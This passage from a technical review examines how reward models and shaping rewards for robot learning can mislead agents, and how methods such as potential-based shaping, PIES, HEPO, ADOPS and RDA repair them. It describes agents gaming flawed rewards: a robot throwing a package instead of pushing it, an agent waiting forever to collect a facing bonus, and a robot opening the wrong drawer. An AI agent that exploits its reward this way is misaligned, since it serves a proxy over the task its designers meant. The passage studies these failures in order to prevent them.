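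### Does the score follow the meaning of the instruction?

Luo and colleagues tested which words in an instruction affect the score by changing the instruction while keeping the video the same. When they changed "open the middle drawer" to "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer scored higher (0.747) than those in which it had opened the top one (0.602). RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer episodes higher, at 4.91 against 4.83 out of 5. Both models' scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the robot had to open.

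A model's score for a video can also change when the instruction is reworded but its meaning stays the same. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 robot videos and 21,673 rewordings of the videos' instructions. They counted how often a model gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5), depending on the wording.

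| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Action reworded as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more stable. Contradictions were also associated with worse decisions. The three general-purpose models in the table had similar average errors on the hardest rewordings, but when Jeung and colleagues had each model pick the best of 20 attempts at a task, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's choices fell short of the best one by 1.33 points on average, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.1 and 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

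This problem could make the result of a training run depend on wording that the designer thought was unimportant. It would not make the reward fluctuate from episode to episode, because a run usually keeps one wording throughout.

Averaging the scores over several rewordings reduced the contradictions but required more queries. Jeung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty for giving different scores to equivalent instructions. On the hardest rewordings, contradictions fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. Much of that gain probably came from training on scored robot videos rather than from the penalty, since the RoboReward model of the same size reached 8.6% without it.

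A model can be stable under rewording without understanding the instruction. One that ignored the word "middle" would be perfectly stable when someone rephrased it. RoboReward-8B was the most stable model in the table, but it could not tell which drawer the robot should open. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on videos in which the robot does the same thing to a different object in the same scene. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but these came from across its whole dataset. The action or setting probably revealed the mismatch in most of them, so the model rarely had to work out which of two drawers the instruction meant.

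## Ways to keep the guidance and limit the distortion

Some designers can avoid shaping, for example by starting the agent in a simplified copy of the world, as GridToPix did. Others have to make the extra reward safer, either by basing it on a potential function, limiting its influence during training, or revising it after seeing what the agent learned.

### Potentials for a running humanoid

Potential-based shaping has the strongest guarantee, but for years researchers tested it mostly on grid worlds and other small problems. In 2023, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, tested it on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The paper compared two forms of three common shaping rewards, which were for staying upright, keeping the body at the right height and moving the legs symmetrically. In the direct form, the robot receives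 its score on every step, and in the potential-based form it receives the change in that score.

The potential-based form sped up learning only slightly. Its main advantage was that the results depended much less on the weights, which made the rewards easier to tune. This is because changing a weight changes the total reward much less. The direct reward for staying upright is worth up to 5 points per step, or 500 points in total with a discount factor of 0.99, so doubling its weight adds up to another 500. In the potential-based form, the robot can gain at most 1 point in total because the score only ranges from 0 to 1, so doubling the weight adds at most 1 point.

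Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the difference because including it made training unstable. This gives up the formal guarantee, but it changes the total of all three rewards by at most 0.06 points per step, compared with the up to 10 points available for running at the right speed.

### Choosing the size of a potential

The theorem allows a potential of any size, but a badly chosen size can slow learning down. Müller and Kudenko worked out limits for tasks that give a reward of $r_g$ at the goal and $r_0$ on every other step. Let $Q_0$ be the learner's initial estimate for every action. The first success should turn out better than the learner expected, and the first failed ending should turn out worse. This requires

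$$r_0 - (1-\gamma)Q_0 < \Phi(s) < r_g - (1-\gamma)Q_0.$$

If success earns 1, other steps earn 0 and the initial value estimates are 0, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a designer gives the state next to the goal a potential of 10. When the agent first reaches the goal, the potential drops to zero and the agent receives 1 − 10 = −9. This makes reaching the goal look like a mistake at first, although the learner will eventually learn that failing earns even less.

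Correcting a mismatch between the rewards and the initial estimates requires shifting the potential by a constant, because rescaling the potential can't correct it. The shift adds $b = (1-\gamma)Q_0 - r_0$ to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode.

Müller and Kudenko tested this in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses 1 point per step. They used the car's speed as the potential. The formula gives a shift of about 1, which produced the best policies. The agent reliably solved the task with only one other shift, 0.

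In a grid world that also subtracted 1 point per step, the shift gave the agent a one-time reward of about 20 for ending the episode in any way, including by running out of time. Some agents got stuck returning to the place where time had run out before.

### Letting a vision-language model build the potential

Somebody still has to write the potential, as Yadav and colleagues did by hand when they repaired OVRL-v2's facing reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, automate this step. The designer supplies a short description of the goal, such as "Open the microwave door." Every 4,000 training steps, the program picks 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks a vision-language model which image in each pair is closer to the goal. A smaller network then learns a score $g$ for each image that fits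 these answers, using

$$P(i \text{ is closer than } j) = \frac{e^{g(i)}}{e^{g(i)} + e^{g(j)}}.$$

The program squashes the score into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 to get the potential. This keeps the potential below the goal reward, which is 1 point per step of success. The program sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode. After each update, it recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience, so old and new experience use the same potential.

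The best policy stays the same whatever the vision-language model answers. Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the wrong answer every time. In a door-opening task, these agents learned more slowly at first than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task and ended up ahead. The wrong answers may have helped by making the agents explore more.

Shaping with the model's real answers improved learning on all seven robot-arm tasks, though only slightly on two, opening a drawer and opening a door. The model's answers on those two tasks were 48% and 49% correct, no better than always choosing the same image. The best accuracy was 75%, on the microwave task. One of the two models had a strong order bias and chose the second image in more than 80% of comparisons.

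Müller and Kudenko also tried adding a score learned in much the same way directly to the success reward, without turning it into a potential. This worked about as well as using a potential for opening a window and a microwave, but it hindered learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch.

This method addresses part of the problem with the robot that opened the wrong drawer. If a model that confuses two drawers supplies only the potential, it may guide the robot to the wrong one, but the robot won't earn the task reward for opening it. However, the program needs another way to detect when the right drawer is open, and real robots often lack one.

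### AtlasVA's maps of success and danger

*AtlasVA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds the shaping reward from the agent's own successes and failures. It divides the environment into cells and keeps two maps that give each cell a value from 0 to 1. The affinity map at first shows how close each cell is to the goal, then gradually shifts to showing how often successful attempts passed through it. The danger map at first marks obvious hazards such as corners and holes, then gradually shifts to showing where failed attempts ended.

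If $A$ is the affinity map, $D$ is the danger map, and the agent moves from cell $p$ to cell $p'$, it receives the task reward plus

$$\lambda_A\,[A(p') - A(p)] - \lambda_D\,D(p').$$

The combined reward does not keep the guarantee of potential-based shaping, although the paper's abstract describes the maps that way. The danger penalty is not a difference in potential, so the agent can lose points on every step it spends in a risky cell. Wang and colleagues chose this deliberately so that the agent prefers a safe route to a hazardous shortcut. In their navigation task, $\lambda_D$ is 0.1 and success earns 1 point, so ten steps through cells with the maximum danger value would cancel the reward for success.

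The danger map could also mislead the agent, because it records where attempts failed but not why. If many attempts run out of time just short of the goal, the map will start to penalize the agent for approaching the goal.

The affinity reward doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions either, because the difference leaves out the discount factor and the potential doesn't return to zero at the end. But the distortion is limited, because as long as the map stays fixed during an episode, the total affinity reward can't exceed the weight $\lambda_A$, however many loops the agent makes. $\lambda_A$ is between 0.05 and 0.3 in the four sets of tasks, so the agent can't earn as much by wandering as by succeeding promptly.

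The navigation task also has a bonus for facing the goal. Wang and colleagues don't give its formula or weight, so it could be a fairly safe reward for turning toward the goal or a riskier bonus for every step spent facing it.

AtlasVA succeeded in 93% of tasks on average, compared with 78% for VAGEN, the strongest open-source competitor. In navigation it reached 86%, so the facing bonus did not stop it from learning the task. Removing the shaping reward lowered success. But the reward accounts for only part of these scores, because the agent also sees the maps as images, including hints about distances and traps that the program calculates for each new layout.

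### Fading the shaping out

Another approach is to let the extra reward distort the agent's behavior at first and then remove it. In policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give the agent two sets of estimates. One predicts its return from the task reward and the other its return from the extra reward, which they call advice. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

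$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \xi\,Q_{\text{advice}}(s,a).$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent follows only the task estimates, which never included the advice. The agent can still reach the best policy if it explores enough and has enough training time left.

Behboudian and colleagues developed PIES after finding a mistake in an earlier method, which was supposed to turn any advice into a safe potential while the agent trained. The earlier method corrected for the potential's initial value when it should have used the current one. Agents given bad advice settled on a bad policy. Fixing the mistake made the method safe, but even good advice no longer sped up learning.

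In a four-cell grid, PIES found the shortest route even when the advice rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the best fading speed for each case, setting $C$ to 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice in the small grid. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to find a suitable speed by trial and error.

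Fading also fails if the agent needs the extra reward throughout training. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of PIES in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that agents depend on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They faded this bonus to zero over the first half of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

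### Making the task reward a constraint

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, keep the extra reward throughout training and adjust the weight of the task reward instead. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies at once. One policy, $\pi_H$, learns only from the extra reward, which they call the heuristic reward. The main policy, π, solves

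$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H),$$

where $J$ is the expected return from the task reward and $H$ is the expected return from the heuristic reward. The main policy therefore has to do the task at least as well as a policy that ignores the task reward.

In each round of training, the main policy and $\pi_H$ each run half of the episodes, and both learn from all of them. If the task reward on a step is $r$ and the heuristic reward is $h$, the main policy learns from $(1+\alpha)r + h$. The program raises $\alpha$ when the main policy does worse on the task than $\pi_H$ and lowers it, but never below zero, when the main policy does better, so the designer doesn't have to choose the balance between the two rewards.

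Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with heuristic rewards that experts had carefully designed. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the heuristic reward scores about 1. Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Training | Score on the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Sum of the two | 0.84 |
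| Task reward plus the heuristic as a potential | 0.02 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

On average, a HEPO run had a 62% chance of beating a run with the heuristic reward alone.

Lee and colleagues conclude from the potential's low score that the theorem's guarantee "rarely holds in practice". This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem doesn't guarantee what a training run will find. They also used a poor potential, the heuristic reward for a single step, instead of an estimate of all future reward. Jeon and colleagues also built their potentials from single-step rewards, but their humanoid already received an informative task reward on every step. Many of Lee and colleagues' tasks rewarded only success, so the potential had to provide nearly all the guidance.

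Lee and colleagues then tried HEPO with rewards written by non-experts. Twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a reward for training a robot arm to open a cabinet. They could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward. Half tested their rewards with HEPO and half with ordinary PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one method. Lee and colleagues then used both methods to train new policies on all twelve final rewards.

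The average score was 0.94 with HEPO and 0.44 with PPO, where 1 is PPO's score with the experts' reward. HEPO did better with nine of the twelve rewards. One student's reward was similar to the experts', but weighted the penalty on the arm's actions at 1 instead of 7.5. PPO scored 0.30 with it and HEPO scored 1.68.

The other three rewards scored zero with both methods, and one of HEPO's nine wins was a score of only 0.07. Two of the three zero-scoring rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO's constraint doesn't help in such cases, because if $\pi_H$ never opens the cabinet, a main policy that never opens it also meets the constraint. HEPO also isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy.

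### Shaping that depends on the agent's actions

With a state potential, the total shaping reward an agent can expect does not depend on its actions. Forbes and colleagues prove that this condition is stricter than necessary to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose the best action leads to a task return of 10 and another leads to 8. An extra reward could add 1.5 to the second action and nothing to the first, and the first would still be better, by 10 to 9.5. No state potential can produce this difference between the two actions.

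Their method, ADOPS, changes an extra reward only when it would alter which action is best. It needs separate estimates of the task return and the shaping return. Let $V_E$ be the task return that the program expects from a state under the current policy, $Q_E$ the task return it expects after a particular action, and $V_I$ the expected shaping return. The shaping reward at which the action would be exactly as good as the policy's average is

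$$F^* = V_E(s) - Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) - \gamma V_I(s').$$

If an action is worse than average for the task, the program caps the action's shaping reward just below $F^*$. If the action is average or better, the program raises that reward to at least $F^*$. In the example, the weaker action's extra reward of 5 would drop to just under 2, assuming the policy already prefers the better action.

The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes these estimates are accurate. It also assumes that training doesn't settle on a policy when changing one action would make it better, in a sense the paper defines. Neither assumption is certain to hold with neural networks, especially early in training. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a version that phases the correction in gradually.

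In *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 20 runs per method, ADOPS and its variants scored significantly higher than the version of PIES tested. The version with the gradual correction also scored higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). These results are encouraging, but they come from a single video game.

The same experiments show that a bonus for unfamiliar situations can fit badly into potential-based form. Agents never scored a point when trained with one method, which lets them collect the bonuses and then cancels them all with a penalty on the last step, so that the final potential is zero. With γ at 0.99, cancelling bonuses with a discounted total of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a final penalty of about 23,000.

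### Rewriting the reward after watching the agent

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, a system that revises the reward itself. It starts from a written instruction, for example to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. A vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward programs. RDA trains a policy with each program and records videos of the results. The vision-language model then scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score.

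RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score and summarizes what went wrong. The model uses this summary to clarify the subtasks and write new reward programs. For example, it might change the subtask "push the package to the target" to "push the package gently to the target". The cycle then repeats.

The videos can reveal problems that don't show up in the numbers. Eureka, an earlier system, revises its reward programs using success rates and statistics about each part of the reward. On the package task, its robot learned to throw the package to the target, while RDA's robot pushed it as instructed. The throw counts as a success, so a warning triggered by high reward with low success would not catch it.

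GPT-4.1 rated RDA's policies as following the instructions closely on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. Their success rates were comparable to those of other methods. Only RDA solved the hardest tabletop task, plugging in a charger, but on some tasks it succeeded less often than Eureka. Its instruction-following scores may be somewhat too high, because a vision-language model also selected which rewards to keep, so RDA might favour behaviour that such models rate highly. RDA also has no theoretical guarantee.

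### One facing bonus under each repair

Suppose an agent is facing an object it should pick up. Picking it up earns 10 points and ends the episode. The designer also added a bonus of 1 point for each step the agent waits while facing the object. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The table shows the agent's return from this position. The second and third rows use a potential of 1 for facing the object.

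| Repair | Pick it up now | Face it forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| Potential, with the discount factor | 9 | −1 |
| Potential, without the discount factor | 9 | 0 |
| PIES | 10 | 100ξ |
| HEPO | 10 | 100 |
| ADOPS | 10 | just under 10 |

Both potentials make picking up the object the better choice. Leaving out the discount factor does no harm here because the potential is small compared with the task reward.

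With PIES, waiting remains the better choice until ξ falls below 0.1. The agent may therefore spend the first nine tenths of the fading period learning to wait and then have to unlearn it.

HEPO does not fix this bonus. A policy trained on the bonus alone faces the object forever and never picks it up, so its task return is zero. The main policy can do the same and still meet the constraint. Training would favor picking up the object only if α were above 9, but nothing raises α that high.

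EIPO, an earlier method, uses a policy trained only on the task reward as the standard for its constraint. If that policy had learned to pick up the object promptly, the constraint would rule out waiting. But such policies often learn little when rewards are sparse, and EIPO scored only 0.27 on HEPO's 29 tasks.

If the agent already picks up the object promptly, ADOPS cuts the bonus from 1 to just under the break-even value of 0.1 per step. If the agent has instead learned to wait forever, ADOPS raises the shaping reward for picking up the object until doing so is as good as waiting. The agent then has to try picking it up from time to time. Once it does so fairly regularly, waiting becomes worse than average and ADOPS reduces the bonus.

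RDA's effect would depend on its judge. The judge should give a low score to a video of an agent that never picks up the object. Unless the instruction mentions speed, however, it might give full marks to an agent that waits until the last moment to pick it up, because that agent has still completed the subtask.

Every method in the table needs a reliable measure of task success during training, and none of them corrects a task reward that is itself wrong. If the task reward is the same for opening either of two drawers, a potential preserves the best policies for that faulty reward, PIES ends up optimizing it, and HEPO and ADOPS use it to evaluate the agent's behaviour. The robot may then learn to open the wrong drawer even though the method is working as intended. The designer has to repair the task reward separately, as Luo and colleagues did by re-rendering the scene with the other objects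 back in place.

RDA can work around a success test that is too loose, as it did with the thrown package. But it relies on a vision-language model to detect the problem, and such models can miss mistakes like using the wrong drawer.
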